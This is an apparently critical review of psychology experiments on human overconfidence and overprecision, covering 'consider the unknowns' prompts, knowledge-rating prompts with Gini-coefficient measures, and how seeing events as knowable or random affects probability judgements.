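The stakes can be worked out with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability a person gives and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better, and someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25. If people with unchanged accuracy lower every probability by 5 points, their score changes by:

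0.05² − 2 × 0.05 × (overconfidence score as a fraction)

A uniform cut in confidence improves the Brier score by 0.013 for people who are 15.3 points overconfident, but worsens it by 0.005 for people who are 2.6 points underconfident. These two cases correspond to the topics on which Study 3's participants were and were not overconfident before the prompt. Across all topics, where overconfidence averaged 5.5 points, a uniform cut would have improved the score by only 0.003. A prompt that lowered confidence selectively could improve it more.

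To test for selectivity, Walters and colleagues first identified the topics on which people were overconfident. They used the answers that the group not asked to consider the unknowns gave before receiving any prompt. If they had chosen the topics with the worst scores among the people who would later consider the unknowns, some of those scores would have been bad by chance and would have improved on the next ten questions whatever the prompt did. People were overconfident about presidents, calories in food, calories in drinks, and atomic weights. They were well calibrated or underconfident about life expectancy, distances from Kansas City, state populations, film revenues, and fuel economy.

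On the four subjects where people were overconfident, considering the unknowns lowered the overconfidence score from 15.3 to 6.8 points. On the other five, the score did not change significantly (−2.6 to −3.9). The technique appeared to reduce overconfidence selectively, but the 7.2-point difference between the two changes fell just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = .063, 95% CI −0.4 to 14.8).

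Confidence may still have fallen uniformly across subjects. The confidence interval for the improvement runs from 3.2 to 13.9 points on overconfident subjects and from −4.0 to 6.2 on the others. A drop of 5 points on every subject, about how much stated probabilities fell overall, would be consistent with both intervals.

The analysis also used overconfidence scores, which would have fallen if people happened to get easier questions about drinks in the second block. Showing that the prompt selectively lowers *confidence* requires the stated probabilities for each kind of subject, which the paper does not report separately. The data are public, so someone could check.

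If confidence did fall more on some subjects, the response scale might be part of the reason, because participants could not answer below 50%. Someone who was already at 50% on a pair of distant cities could not report less confidence, however many unknowns she listed, while someone who was 90% sure about a pair of presidents could. Underconfident people may have been near 50% more often, in which case the prompt would seem not to lower their confidence only because the scale left them little room to report a drop.

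The researchers also used only five questions on each subject. People may be overconfident about food calories in general, or these five questions may have been misleading. In that case, a prompt that worked on this set might not be selective on another.

Later descriptions leave out most of this uncertainty. The abstract says that the prompt "selectively reduced confidence" but does not mention that the key test fell short of significance. Walters goes further in *How Managers Can Curb Overconfidence*, an article in the business school magazine INSEAD Knowledge. He writes that the prompt reduced confidence only where it was misplaced, and he calls considering the alternative a blunt instrument that can make well-calibrated people lose confidence unnecessarily. Study 3 gives little support for that warning, because considering the alternative had no significant effect on overconfidence scores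 in either kind of subject.

### Real doubt or a hint?

Participants may have lowered their probabilities because they thought the researchers wanted them to, which psychologists call a demand effect. The prompt makes this a serious possibility, because someone who has just written down two things she doesn't know will look inconsistent if she then says she is 95% sure. She can avoid that by writing 85% without having changed her mind.

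The other prompt provides some evidence against this explanation. Asking people why an answer they rejected might be right also hints that they could be wrong, yet it had less effect on stated probabilities, and none in Study 2. But this hint may be weaker, because arguing for another answer can seem like a debating exercise, while listing gaps in one's own knowledge is closer to admitting that one shouldn't be so sure.

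Study 2 also rewarded honest probabilities, but only weakly. Two participants, drawn at random, would receive a bonus that depended partly on their Brier scores. Improving the score by 0.05 would have earned a winner $5, but each participant had only a 2 in 254 chance of winning, so the expected gain was about four cents. A participant who wanted to please the researchers, or just to look consistent, would have lost very little money by doing so.

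Evidence of selectivity would count against a demand effect, because a general hint to be modest should lower probabilities on every subject. This makes the uncertain result in Study 3 more important. A clearer test would compare the prompt with a task that takes similar effort but contains no hint, such as writing down two relevant things one *does* know. The 1980 experiments included such a group, which wrote supporting reasons, but Walters and colleagues compared their prompts only with each other and with no writing at all.

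Question order is a separate problem, because everyone in Study 3 answered the ordinary questions first and the prompted ones second. No group answered a second block without a prompt. People may have become less sure because they had found the first ten questions hard or because they were tired. Some drift is plausible, since people can express more uncertainty in a second round even without a prompt.

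But drift can't easily explain why considering the unknowns lowered stated probabilities by 3.0 points more than considering the alternative did, because both groups answered in the same order. If the whole 2.0-point fall in the group that considered the alternative was drift, then considering the unknowns lowered stated probabilities by about 3 points instead of 5. Study 2 avoided this problem because each participant answered under only one condition, and it found a fall of 4.3 points.

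### Unknowns that people cannot recognise

Walters and colleagues distinguish two ways of overlooking a missing fact, using the example of an analyst judging whether Iraq has nuclear weapons. If she knows that such weapons can require enriched uranium but doesn't ask herself whether Iraq has any, they call this a retrievable unknown, because a prompt could bring it to mind. If she has never heard of enriched uranium, the unknown is unretrievable. Reflection won't lead her to list it, because she would first have to learn why it matters.

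The prompt should therefore work only for people who know enough to recognise what they are missing. People who know little about a subject have the most unknowns and are the least able to name them, while experts may notice the important gaps without help. In the bicycle experiment, the 18 students who knew most about bicycles were about as likely to name features they had not read about (1.78) as features they had (2.22), though 18 people are too few to settle the point. The prompt may help people in between the most, since they would recognise a gap if they thought of it but usually don't. Walters and colleagues did not compare people with different levels of knowledge.

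Some of the missing facts that people list are irrelevant. In a sample answer from Study 3, about whether a cup of drained, canned green beans has fewer calories than a piece of chicken, the participant wrote, "What size can of green beans and is salt added?" But the question had already fixed the amount at one cup, and salt has no calories. Knowing the can size or whether salt was added should not change anyone's confidence, so these facts are not unknown evidence by the researchers' definition. If listing such facts lowers someone's probability estimate, she has become less sure for a bad reason, even if she was too sure to begin with.

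The instructions may encourage this, because participants must list two unknowns for every question, whether or not two important ones exist. A person who knows a subject well may have to invent one. Walters and colleagues also say they don't know whether specific unknowns, such as whether a football team's quarterback is fit to play, affect people more or less than general ones, such as how the two teams match up.

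One alternative is to ask people what would matter before they see the evidence. Sanbonmatsu and colleagues found that people made less extreme judgements of a product when they first considered which criteria they would use. A list made in advance is less likely to be shaped by what the description mentions. People can check the list for gaps afterwards, but it still can't include criteria they have never heard of.

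### Later tests and interval estimates

Independent replications of "consider the unknowns" are hard to find, so the evidence for it still comes mainly from two experiments by one team. Related work usually measures something else. For instance, *Knowing Unknowns in an Age of Information Overload* reports that people browsing the internet resisted factual information less when they were aware of how complete their information was, which is different from being less sure of an answer.

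Walters and colleagues suggested that asking people to consider both the unknowns and the alternative might work better than either prompt alone. Müller and Holzinger (2026) used something close to this combination as the control condition in *When Truth Misleads*, a study of how to correct misinformation. Austrian university students judged three claims, including one that 5G mobile networks damage people's health. The control group of about 20 had about seven minutes to write down reasons for and against a claim and what made them uncertain about it.

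Their confidence rose by an average of 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 10, so reflection had essentially no effect. This is only weak evidence against the earlier result, because the group was very small and writing reasons *for* a claim may have offset any doubts. Müller and Holzinger also used confidence ratings instead of probabilities, and three claims are too few to measure anyone's calibration. The accuracy results are even harder to use, because Müller and Holzinger treat the vaccine claim as true in the main text but list it in the supplement as the false claim that vaccines alter human genetic material.

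The prompt has not been shown to widen intervals either. Walters and colleagues left that question to future research, but they had good reason to think it might. Someone estimating the cost of an advertising campaign has no single rejected answer to argue for, so telling her to "consider the alternative" makes little sense, but she can always list what she doesn't know about the campaign. If she had been treating her guesses about those things as facts, her interval should widen once she notices.

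But lowering a probability is easier than widening an interval by the right amount. Someone who realises that she doesn't know the price of television slots can say 70% instead of 80% without working out how much that price matters. To widen an interval by the right amount, she needs some idea of how far the price could vary and how much of the total it makes up. Gomilsek and colleagues' participants thought about why their first estimates might be wrong, and often changed those estimates, but did not generally give wider intervals. Listing unknowns might have the same result if people respond to each one with a new best guess.

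## Rating one's own knowledge before giving a probability

Asking people to rate how well they know a subject is much simpler than asking them to write down contrary reasons or missing facts. Writing these down takes effort, and it gives people new material to think about as well as a reminder that they might be wrong. With a rating, people must decide for themselves what their level of knowledge means for their probabilities. The rating should help if people are too sure because they forget how little they know, but not if they remember this and can't express it as a number.

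In an experiment with 960 people, Soll and colleagues found that asking people to rate their own knowledge before giving a probability made no difference on average. This is the most direct test of whether reflecting on one's uncertainty reduces overprecision, because the prompt consisted only of a question about the person's own knowledge, and because the researchers could calculate the correct probability for every question from data. Their 2023 manuscript, which supplies all the figures below, reports this experiment and two earlier ones. Their article in *Management Science*, published in November 2024, reports four experiments, and its abstract gives the same main conclusion.

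### Three explanations for overprecision

Suppose someone has to estimate the probability that a randomly chosen worker in Philadelphia commutes for less than 15 minutes, for 15 to 29 minutes, and so on. She may put too much probability on too few of these categories for any or all of the three reasons Soll and colleagues give. She may underestimate how much commuting times vary, overestimate how much she knows about them, or know that her knowledge of Philadelphia is limited but not spread her probabilities more widely to allow for it.

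To tell the explanations apart, researchers need to compare a person's distribution with two others. Comparing it with the real distribution of commuting times shows whether it makes commuting times look more or less varied than they are. Comparing it with the distribution that her accuracy justifies shows whether she is overprecise.

### Measuring how concentrated a distribution is

Soll and colleagues explain their measure with an imaginary judge who estimates the time of a randomly chosen finisher of the 2016 Boston Marathon.

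| Finishing time | Judge's probability | Actual share of runners |
|---|---|---|
| Under 3 hours | 5% | 5.5% |
| 3:00 to 3:59 | 12% | 57.6% |
| 4:00 to 4:59 | 25% | 28.7% |
| 5:00 to 5:59 | 38% | 7.8% |
| 6 hours or more | 20% | 0.4% |

The judge thinks the runners are much slower than they are. A Lorenz curve shows how concentrated his probabilities are by plotting their running total, from the category he thinks most likely to the one he thinks least likely. His top category has 38%, his top two have 63%, his top three 83% and his top four 95%. Economists use the same kind of curve to show how much of a country's wealth belongs to its richest people. If the judge had given every category 20%, the curve would be a straight diagonal line. The more probability he puts in a few categories, the further the curve bulges above that line.

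The Gini coefficient turns the bulge into a number. For N categories, Soll and colleagues calculate it as:

Gini coefficient = N/(N − 1) × (2 × area under the curve − 1)

The coefficient is 0 when every category has the same probability and 1 when a single category has all the probability. The area under the judge's curve is 0.658, so his coefficient is 5/4 × (2 × 0.658 − 1) = 0.395.

The same calculation for the actual runners, starting with the most common category, gives 0.689, so the judge spread his probabilities more widely across the categories than the runners were spread. On this comparison alone, he looks too cautious.

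The remaining comparison adds up the categories' actual shares in the order the judge ranked them. This shows how much confidence his ranking justified.

| Running totals | Top category | Top two | Top three | Top four | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's probabilities | 38% | 63% | 83% | 95% | 0.395 |
| Actual shares, most common first | 57.6% | 86.3% | 94.1% | 99.6% | 0.689 |
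| Actual shares, in the judge's order | 7.8% | 36.5% | 36.9% | 94.5% | −0.121 |

The judge gave a combined probability of 63% to the two categories he ranked highest, but they held only 36.5% of the runners. His probabilities were too high by an average of 25.8 percentage points over the four running totals, which is half the difference between his coefficient and the one his ranking justified. The coefficient his ranking justified is negative because some of the categories he ranked highest contained very few runners.

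The example shows how someone can overestimate how much the world varies and still be badly overprecise. Moore, Carter and Yang had found this with balls bouncing down a board of pegs. Nisbett and Kunda (1985) had also found that students overestimated the spread of their fellow students' attitudes and habits, by about 10% on average.

Soll and colleagues preferred the Gini coefficient to the standard deviation because it requires no assumptions about where runners fall within an open-ended category such as "6 hours or more". They point out that it depends on the number of categories and where the end ones begin. It also ignores the order of the categories. Someone who splits her probability between "under 3 hours" and "6 hours or more" gets the same coefficient as someone who splits it between two neighbouring categories, although an interval covering her answers would be far wider. A change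 in concentration is therefore not quite the same as a change in interval width.

### Giving people information and taking it away

The 594 participants in Experiment 1 came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They answered questions about commuting times, education, home prices, household incomes and daily high temperatures. Each question was about a city drawn at random from a list of large American cities, so the results don't depend on the researchers picking misleading cases. Participants set sliders to show the relative chances that a random person, household or day would fall into each category.

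About half of them also saw the median for that city. Someone who knows the median household income in Cleveland, for example, has a good idea of where to centre her distribution, while someone who doesn't should spread her probabilities more widely.

People didn't do this. The average Gini coefficient was 0.437 without the median and 0.433 with it. But the median made people more accurate, so the coefficient that their accuracy justified rose from 0.212 to 0.266. Their probabilities were about 11 points too high on average without the median and about 8 points too high with it, and all of that improvement came from better answers.

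The experiment was large enough for this result to be informative. The reported test statistics imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.02 to +0.01 for the median's effect on concentration, which excludes the 0.05 increase that people's greater accuracy justified.

Soll and colleagues had expected people to allow for their ignorance, but not enough. That would have made people's distributions flatter than the real ones, as with the bouncing balls. Instead, people's distributions were slightly more concentrated than the real ones (0.435 against 0.404). The researchers concluded that people have a roughly unbiased impression of how much the world varies and report it without widening it to allow for being wrong.

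The averages are close partly because errors on different subjects cancelled out. Among people who did not see the median, the coefficient was 0.418 for household incomes, well above the true 0.282, and 0.514 for temperatures, below the true 0.600. Underestimating how much the world varies may well explain some of the overprecision about incomes, but it can't explain the overprecision about temperatures.

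People may also have failed to widen their distributions because they misunderstood the question. The chance that a random worker falls into each category sounds like the share of workers in each category, so participants may have thought the researchers wanted their best guess of the shares in the city, which wouldn't need widening. Or they may never have thought about their ignorance, because those who weren't given the median didn't know that others were.

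In Experiment 2, Soll and colleagues made the difference in knowledge obvious. The 672 participants answered two rounds of three questions each. The researchers told some participants the most common category in both rounds, some in neither, some only in the first and some only in the second. They announced any change between rounds, so participants who had this help only in the first round read before the second that they would no longer get it. They also asked for people's "confidence" in each category instead of its "chances", because people associate "confidence" with their own knowledge.

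People still didn't spread out their probabilities when the information was taken away, or concentrate them when it was given. Those without the information were overprecise by about 11 points in both rounds. Those with it were overprecise by only about 8 points in the first round and 7 in the second, again because their answers were more accurate.

Concentration fell slightly from the first round to the second, by the equivalent of about one percentage point of confidence, but the fall did not differ detectably between the four groups. Even people who had just gained information, and so should have become surer, seem to have become a little less sure. In Walters and colleagues' Study 3, the prompted questions always came second, so similar drift could have contributed to the fall in stated probability. The tasks were very different, but drift of this size would account for only about a fifth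 of that fall.

### Asking people how sure they are

Soll and colleagues changed what people knew in their first two experiments, then in Experiment 3 asked people how much they thought they knew. The 960 participants came from an online research panel, and their average age was 49. To take part, they had to pass a short arithmetic test, which about 40% of applicants failed.

The questions now had only five categories each, such as commutes of under 15 minutes, 15 to 29, 30 to 44, 45 to 59, and 60 or more. Half of the participants picked the category they thought was most common in a city and then gave the chance that a randomly chosen worker there was in it. The other half estimated what percentage of workers were in the most common category, "whichever category that happens to be", without having to say which one it was.

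Only the first of these questions depends on picking the right category. Allowing for one's ignorance can raise or lower the probability of many events, but here it can only lower it, because any category picked by mistake contains fewer people than the most common one. So unless people were certain of their choices, the chances they gave should have been lower than the percentages.

Half of the people in each group also rated their knowledge for every question, on a five-point scale from "not at all confident" to "extremely confident". Those who had picked a category rated their confidence that it was the most common one, and the others rated their confidence that they could pick the most common one.

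| Question | Average answer | Truth |
|---|---|---|
| What percentage is in the most common category, whichever it is? | 42.4% | 41.0% |
| What is the chance that a random case is in the category you picked? | 41.0% | 28.0% |

People's average estimate of the size of the most common category was almost exactly right. But they gave nearly the same number for the category they had picked, as though they couldn't have picked the wrong one.

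A little arithmetic shows what they should have said. Suppose the most common category contains 41% of workers, which leaves 59% for the other four, or 14.75% each. If someone picks the most common category half the time, and her wrong picks fall evenly on the other four, then the chance that a random worker is in the category she picked is:

0.5 × 41% + 0.5 × 14.75% ≈ 28%

This matches the true figure, so people may have picked the right category about half the time. But their wrong picks were probably not spread evenly, because people are more likely to confuse the most common category with the second most common than with a rare one. If wrong picks were usually fairly common categories, people must have been right less than half the time to end up at 28%.

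The two groups' answers differed by 1.4 points, which was not statistically significant. The test statistics imply a 95% confidence interval from about −1 to +4 points, but the difference should have been about 14 points. This is good evidence that people hardly adjust for the chance that they have picked the wrong category.

It is weaker evidence that they know how much the world varies. Their average estimates of the largest category's size ranged only from 37.5% for ages to 44.6% for temperatures, while the true figures ranged from 29.7% for education to 50.6% for incomes. People overestimated the largest education category by 12.8 points and underestimated the largest income category by 7.7. Many may just have thought that about 40% sounded right for the largest of five categories. That would explain the similar answers to both questions, and it would mean the close match with reality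 was partly luck.

### The confidence question had no average effect

People who rated their knowledge gave almost the same estimates as people who didn't (p = .956). But this comparison includes participants who estimated the size of the largest category, whom the prompt should not have affected because their answers didn't depend on which category it was. The more relevant comparison covers only participants who had picked a category, and the prompt had no significant effect on their overprecision either (p = .393).

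A non-significant result can also mean that a study was too small. Based on the reported statistics, the prompt changed overprecision by about 1.4 points, with a margin of error of about 3.3 points either way, but the manuscript doesn't report the direction of the change. Even if overprecision fell, the reduction is unlikely to have been more than about 5 points, though it could have been 2 or 3. The experiment would have had a 70% to 85% chance of detecting a reduction in overprecision of 4 to 5 points, which is how much considering the unknowns lowered stated probabilities.

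Soll and colleagues found that it made no difference whether people answered the confidence question before or after each estimate. But this comparison is of limited use, because everyone made six estimates. Those who answered the confidence question afterwards had therefore already seen it before every estimate except their first.

### Unsure people went lower and confident people went higher

People who rated their knowledge gave higher probabilities when they were more confident that they had picked the most common category. Each step up the confidence scale went with an increase of 9.7 points, compared with only 2.4 points among people who estimated the size of the largest category.

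Soll and colleagues fitted a straight line to each group's answers and compared the lines at four of the five confidence ratings.

| Confidence rating | Chance for the picked category, compared with the size of the largest category |
|---|---|
| Not at all confident | 14.1 points lower |
| Slightly confident | 6.8 points lower |
| Very confident | 7.8 points higher |
| Extremely confident | 15.1 points higher |

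People who were unsure of their choice gave lower chances, as they should. They evidently saw that their own ignorance mattered, which counts against the idea that people overlook it. The mistake was that people who were sure of their choice gave chances that were too high. Someone who is certain that 15 to 29 minutes is the most common commute, and who thinks that 40% of workers have such a commute, should say that a random worker has a 40% chance of being one of them. She has no reason to say 55%, because being sure of the category tells her nothing more about which worker the researchers will draw.

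According to Soll and colleagues, people seem to average two feelings of uncertainty, one about the city and one about themselves. Suppose a woman thinks that the most common category contains 40% of workers and the other four contain 15% each. If she is 90% sure that she has picked the right one, the correct answer is 0.9 × 40% + 0.1 × 15% = 37.5%, but the average of 90% and 40% is 65%. If she is only 20% sure, the correct answer is 20% and the average is 30%. Averaging moves her in the right direction when she is unsure, though not far enough, and in the wrong direction when she is sure. (Real participants moved less than this, so they can't have been giving both feelings equal weight.)

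This would explain why a reminder has no effect on average. When people think about their knowledge, those who feel ignorant lower their probabilities and those who feel knowledgeable raise them, so the changes cancel out. Soll and colleagues connect this to work by Tannenbaum, Fox and Ülkümen (2016), who found that people give more extreme probabilities the more they see an event as a matter of knowledge rather than chance.

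### Does the prompt cause this pattern?

Soll and colleagues assigned the confidence question at random, but not people's answers to it. The pattern is therefore a correlation. People who feel surer give higher probabilities, but this doesn't show that the question led them to change their probabilities.

The researchers also couldn't compare confident people who had seen the prompt with confident people who hadn't, because they hadn't asked the second group how confident they were. The table instead compares confident people who saw the prompt with people who answered a different question. Participants who never saw the prompt may have been averaging in the same way. In that case, the prompt changed nothing, so there were no changes to cancel out.

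A simple way to test whether the prompt affected people is to compare the spread of probabilities between those who rated their knowledge and those who didn't. The manuscript does not report this comparison. A prompt that raised some people's probabilities and lowered others' would widen the spread without changing the average. If the spread was wider among people who rated their knowledge, the prompt probably affected them. If it was the same, they were already taking their confidence into account without the prompt.

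Differences in difficulty between cities can't explain much of the correlation. Someone who believes that nearly everybody in a city has a similar commute will be surer which category is most common and will also give that category a higher probability. But the same effect should have appeared among people who estimated the size of the largest category, and their estimates rose only slightly with confidence. The comparison isn't perfect, because those people rated whether they *could* pick the right category and never had to pick one.

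It is also possible that nobody was averaging. Some participants may have given the share of workers they thought were in the category, while others may have misread the question and given the chance that they had picked the right category. Only the second kind of answer would depend heavily on confidence, so a mixture of the two would look like averaging. Soll and colleagues tried to prevent misreading by asking three training questions and then showing participants the correct answers. But they had decided in advance to keep people who got these questions wrong, so some participants probably still misread the question.

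If either account is right, participants had a sense of their own ignorance but used it badly. The remedy depends on which account is right, because clearer wording would correct a misreading but not a mistaken intuition about how to combine the two kinds of uncertainty.

### Do people also overrate their knowledge?

Soll and colleagues think that overprecision comes largely from a tendency to overestimate what one knows, together with mistakes in combining the two kinds of uncertainty. They don't argue that people judge their own knowledge correctly, although the paper's title says that people know they don't know. In Experiment 3, only people who said they were not at all confident gave well-calibrated probabilities.

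Experiment 3 can't show how much of the problem comes from each source, because the researchers measured people's sense of their own knowledge only with confidence ratings. They could have settled this by asking people for the percentage chance that they had picked the most common category, then comparing the answers with how often people were right.

Averaging could cause serious overprecision by itself. Suppose someone correctly believes that the largest category contains 42% of workers and that she has a 50% chance of having picked it. If she averages these numbers, she will say 46%, which is about 18 points above the right answer of about 28%. A prompt that gave people an accurate sense of their own ignorance would not help her, because she already has one.

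The manuscript's abstract says that people "do not know how" to incorporate their ignorance. The published abstract says only that they do not incorporate it appropriately. This is closer to what the experiments can show, because a participant might be able to work out the right answer but not think it worth the effort.

The payments gave participants little reason to take that trouble. In Experiment 3, they could earn up to 20 cents a question under a rule that rewarded honest probabilities. The rule reduced the bonus by 20 cents times the squared difference between the stated probability and the correct one. Saying 41% when the right answer was 28% cost 20 × 0.13² ≈ 0.34 cents, and an error of that size on all six questions cost about 2 cents. Soll and colleagues acknowledge that the incentives were modest and suggest testing larger ones, along with more training in mathematics and statistics.

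### A light prompt

Participants in Experiment 3 rated their confidence with a single click, without having to say why they might have picked the wrong category or which other category might be more common. Walters and colleagues' participants had to write down two things they didn't know, and their probabilities fell. The two results are compatible if listing a specific gap in knowledge changes what people believe, while rating their confidence only records a feeling they already had. But the tasks also differed. Most of Walters and colleagues' questions had a single factual answer that people either knew or didn't, so someone who felt less sure could just give a lower number. Soll and colleagues' participants had to combine that feeling with an estimate of how many people were in the category.

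Nobody has compared asking people to rate their confidence with asking them to list unknowns on the same questions. If people listed unknowns before estimating commuting times and still answered 41% when the correct figure was 28%, their trouble would be in combining the two kinds of uncertainty. If their answers fell to 35%, the confidence question was probably too weak.

The wording of a rating may also contribute to reactivity, which occurs when measuring someone's mental state changes how she performs. Double and Birney (2019), in *Do confidence ratings prime confidence?*, compared people who rated their confidence during a task, people who made an irrelevant rating, and people whose irrelevant rating included the word "confident". The results suggested that the word itself changed people's performance, whether or not they were reflecting on the task. When Double and Birney removed the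 word from the confidence rating, the effect disappeared.

Soll and colleagues' prompt mentioned confidence, so some participants may have responded to that idea rather than to what they knew about commuting in Atlanta. If the word made some of them feel surer, it could have offset a small benefit from reflection. This is speculative, because Double and Birney measured how well people performed, not how well calibrated they were. It is also unclear how general such effects are. *Confidence judgments interfere with perceptual decision making* (2024) cites evidence for and against rating one's confidence altering one's decisions, and *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition* (2019) notes that researchers have looked for the effect of confidence ratings mainly in complex reasoning tasks. A prompt such as "how likely is it that another category is more common?" would avoid the word and point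 people towards the relevant mistake.

The participants were members of the public answering questions about cities they may never have visited. Soll and colleagues say they don't know whether experts used to assessing risks would make the same errors. Poor arithmetic is a less likely explanation for the results, because everyone in Experiment 3 had passed a test with questions such as what half of 20% of 100 is. But the test didn't cover how to combine two uncertain quantities, and there is little reason to think that people who can work out percentages have learned to do that.

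### Letting someone else do the arithmetic

If people can't combine the two kinds of uncertainty, researchers could ask about each one separately and combine the answers themselves. In Experiment 3, they could ask each person both how large the most common category is and how likely they are to have picked it. With average answers of 42.4% and 50%, and the remaining probability divided equally among the other four categories, this gives the correct figure of about 28%.

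The calculation would help even if people overrated their knowledge. If someone gave herself a 70% chance of having picked the right category when the true chance was 50%, the result would be 0.7 × 42.4% + 0.3 × 14.4% ≈ 34%. That is 6 points too high, but less than half the error people made when they gave the probability directly.

Soll and colleagues did not test this in any of the manuscript's three experiments, and the result depends on averaging across topics. People's estimates of the largest category's size were often far off on individual topics, and the calculation would carry those errors into the final probability. For education, people put the largest category at 42.6% when it was 29.7%, so even someone who knew exactly how often she picked the right category would end up with too high a probability.

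## Seeing a question as a matter of knowledge or of chance

Asking people how well they know a subject may also suggest that the answer is knowable. Tannenbaum, Fox and Ülkümen (2017), in *Judgment Extremity and Accuracy Under Epistemic vs. Aleatory Uncertainty*, found that people give probabilities closer to 0% or 100% for events they see as knowable, and more moderate ones for events they see as random. A prompt that makes a question seem more knowable might therefore raise people's confidence, even while reminding them of their ignorance.

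The idea comes from Fox and Ülkümen (2011), who argue that people judge both how uncertain they are and where the uncertainty comes from. One of their examples is the American raid on Osama bin Laden's compound. Whether he was there was mainly a matter of knowledge, while the raid's success was more a matter of chance, although it also depended on facts that the planners could in principle have known.

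### From a feeling of evidence to a number

Tannenbaum and colleagues think that people reach a probability in two steps. People first form an impression of how strongly the evidence favours each possibility, then turn that impression into a number. Whether they see the question as a matter of knowledge or of chance should affect only the second step. For example, someone who thinks that a chess player and a poker player are each 25% stronger than their opponents will probably give the chess player the better chance of winning, because luck matters more in a hand of poker.

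The second step can be written as a formula:

odds of A against B = (strength of A ÷ strength of B)^k

The exponent k measures how sensitive a person's probabilities are to differences in strength. If team A seems twice as strong as team B and k is 1, the odds are 2 to 1, which is a probability of 67%. If k is 2, the odds are 4 to 1 and the probability is 80%. If k is 0, the probability is 50% however unequal the teams are. Tannenbaum and colleagues predicted that k would be higher for events that people see as knowable.

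A high k is a mistake only if the evidence doesn't justify the more extreme probabilities. Chess is more predictable than a hand of poker, so forecasts about chess can reasonably be more extreme.

### Basketball fans and twelve kinds of question

In Study 1, 150 American college basketball fans judged the chances of teams in 28 first-round games of the 2015 national tournament. The researchers showed the organisers' pre-tournament rankings with every question, so all the fans had the same rough guide to the teams' strength. The fans then rated three of their games on ten statements, such as whether the result had an element of randomness. The researchers combined the answers into a score from 1 to 7, with higher scores meaning that a game seemed more knowable and less random.

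Each extra point on this scale went with a probability 3.7 percentage points further from 50%, nearly as much as the 4.2 points a team's chances rose for each place it gained in the rankings. Fans were completely certain of the result 16% of the time in the quarter of cases with the highest ratings, and never in the quarter with the lowest. These are only correlations, however. Thinking they knew a lot about the teams may have led some fans both to give more extreme probabilities and to rate the games as more knowable.

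Study 2 compared topics, using 205 participants recruited through Mechanical Turk. Each answered six of twelve questions, such as whether Nevada is larger than Wyoming and whether Italy would beat Germany at soccer. They also rated the relative strength of the two options, giving 100 to the stronger one and a proportionate number to the other. The researchers used these ratings to estimate k for each topic.

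The average knowability rating ranged from 2.40 for soccer to 6.45 for geography. Topics with higher ratings also had more extreme probabilities (r = 0.91) and higher values of k (r = 0.88). The estimated k was 4.3 times as high for the most knowable topic as for the least. Most participants (81%) also tended to give more extreme probabilities to the questions they themselves rated as more knowable.

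These correlations are very strong, but people may have had good reasons for the difference. Many people have learned that the Atlantic is larger than the Indian Ocean, and 43% of the answers to that question were 0% or 100%, but nobody could have known the result of a soccer match that had not been played yet. The estimates of k also depend on how well the strength ratings capture what matters. The researchers point out that they would have found a lower k for football if they had asked people to rate the coaches instead of the teams.

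Tannenbaum and colleagues suggest two reasons why people might be too sure about knowable things. People may focus on what they know and forget that it could be wrong, whereas thinking about chance reminds them to allow for surprises. Knowable statements are also either true or false, which may lead people to give estimates closer to 0% or 100%. A bet on a roulette wheel has a real probability between the two, so even someone who has bet on nearly every number should not be certain of winning.

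### Changing how people see the same event

In Study 3, 199 participants compared the same pairs of cities in two ways. They judged whether one city had been warmer than the other on average over the previous year, and whether it had been warmer on an arbitrarily selected day of that year. They rated the yearly question as more knowable (4.96 versus 4.35) and gave probabilities for it that were 4.8 percentage points further from 50%. The estimated k was 2.17 for yearly averages and 1.53 for single days.

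But this changed the event as well as how people saw it. Daily temperatures vary more than yearly averages, so people were right to be less sure about a single day. A more relevant finding is that people whose knowability ratings differed more between the two tasks also tended to show a larger difference in k, but the relationship was weak (r = 0.24).

Study 4 kept the event the same. One hundred students at the University of California, Los Angeles, first played a game in which they predicted whether an X or an O would appear next. The researchers told one group to work out the pattern and the other that a computer would generate the letters at random. Both groups saw the same mixture of patterned and random sequences. Both then judged which of two cities would be hotter on the following 1 July. The group that had looked for a pattern gave probabilities 2.9 points further from 50%, and its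 k was 1.44, compared with 0.97 for the other group.

This is fairly weak evidence. The reported p-value of .035 for the 2.9-point difference comes from a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. The usual two-tailed test would give about .07. Students who had guessed at random letters rated the weather as more random, but those who had looked for a pattern did not rate it as more knowable. Without a group that played neither version, it is impossible to tell whether looking for patterns made people surer or guessing made them less sure, though the ratings suggest the second.

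Priming, in which researchers use one task to influence how people do an unrelated one, also calls for caution. The Experimental Philosophy Blog describes a series of spectacular failures to replicate priming effects in social psychology, but describes research on framing, or how the wording of a question affects the answer, as very solid.

Tannenbaum and colleagues also tested framing in a small experiment with 75 professional basketball fans. They told 34 fans that the Chicago Bulls would play the Detroit Pistons on 21 March and asked for the probability that the Bulls would win. The other 41 read that the teams would play on three dates, including 21 March, and gave a probability for the same game. The average was 72% in the first group and 63% in the second. Probabilities were also less extreme in the second group for the other two pairs of teams (p = .003 across all three, one-tailed).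 However, the groups did not differ significantly in how knowable they thought basketball games were, so the reason for the effect is uncertain. The researchers suggest that their question about knowability may have been too general.

The table gives the average distance of people's probabilities from 50%, in percentage points.

| Comparison | More knowable | More random |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1, highest and lowest quarter of ratings | 29 | 18 |
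| Study 2, geography and soccer | 29 | 10 |
| Study 3, yearly average and single day | 30 | 25 |
| Study 4, looking for a pattern and guessing | 21 | 18 |
| Professional basketball, one date and three dates | 18 | 13 |

The differences were 11 and 19 points when the researchers compared ratings or subjects, but only 3 to 5 points when they changed the question or the preceding task. Changing the wording would therefore probably have a smaller effect than the correlations suggest.

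Moore, Carter and Yang's *Wide of the mark* (2015) reports a framing effect in the same direction. People gave overly flat distributions for chance events, but these were less flat, and so closer to the true ones, when the researchers framed the uncertainty as epistemic.

### Effects on accuracy

Tannenbaum and colleagues could measure accuracy in Studies 1, 2 and 4. People who saw events as more knowable were no better or worse at picking the more likely outcome, and their Brier scores did not reliably differ, but they were worse calibrated. In Study 1, the calibration score was 0.008 for the quarter of answers with the highest knowability ratings and 0.002 for the quarter with the lowest. The square roots of these scores give a typical gap between probability and frequency of about 9 percentage points for the highest quarter and 4 for the lowest.

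Their better resolution roughly made up for this. In Study 1, resolution was 0.070 in the highest quarter and 0.039 in the lowest. Some of this gain may come from the method, because the researchers sorted probabilities into ten-point bands. People who use more of the scale spread their answers over more bands, which can raise measured resolution even if they are no better at telling likely events from unlikely ones.

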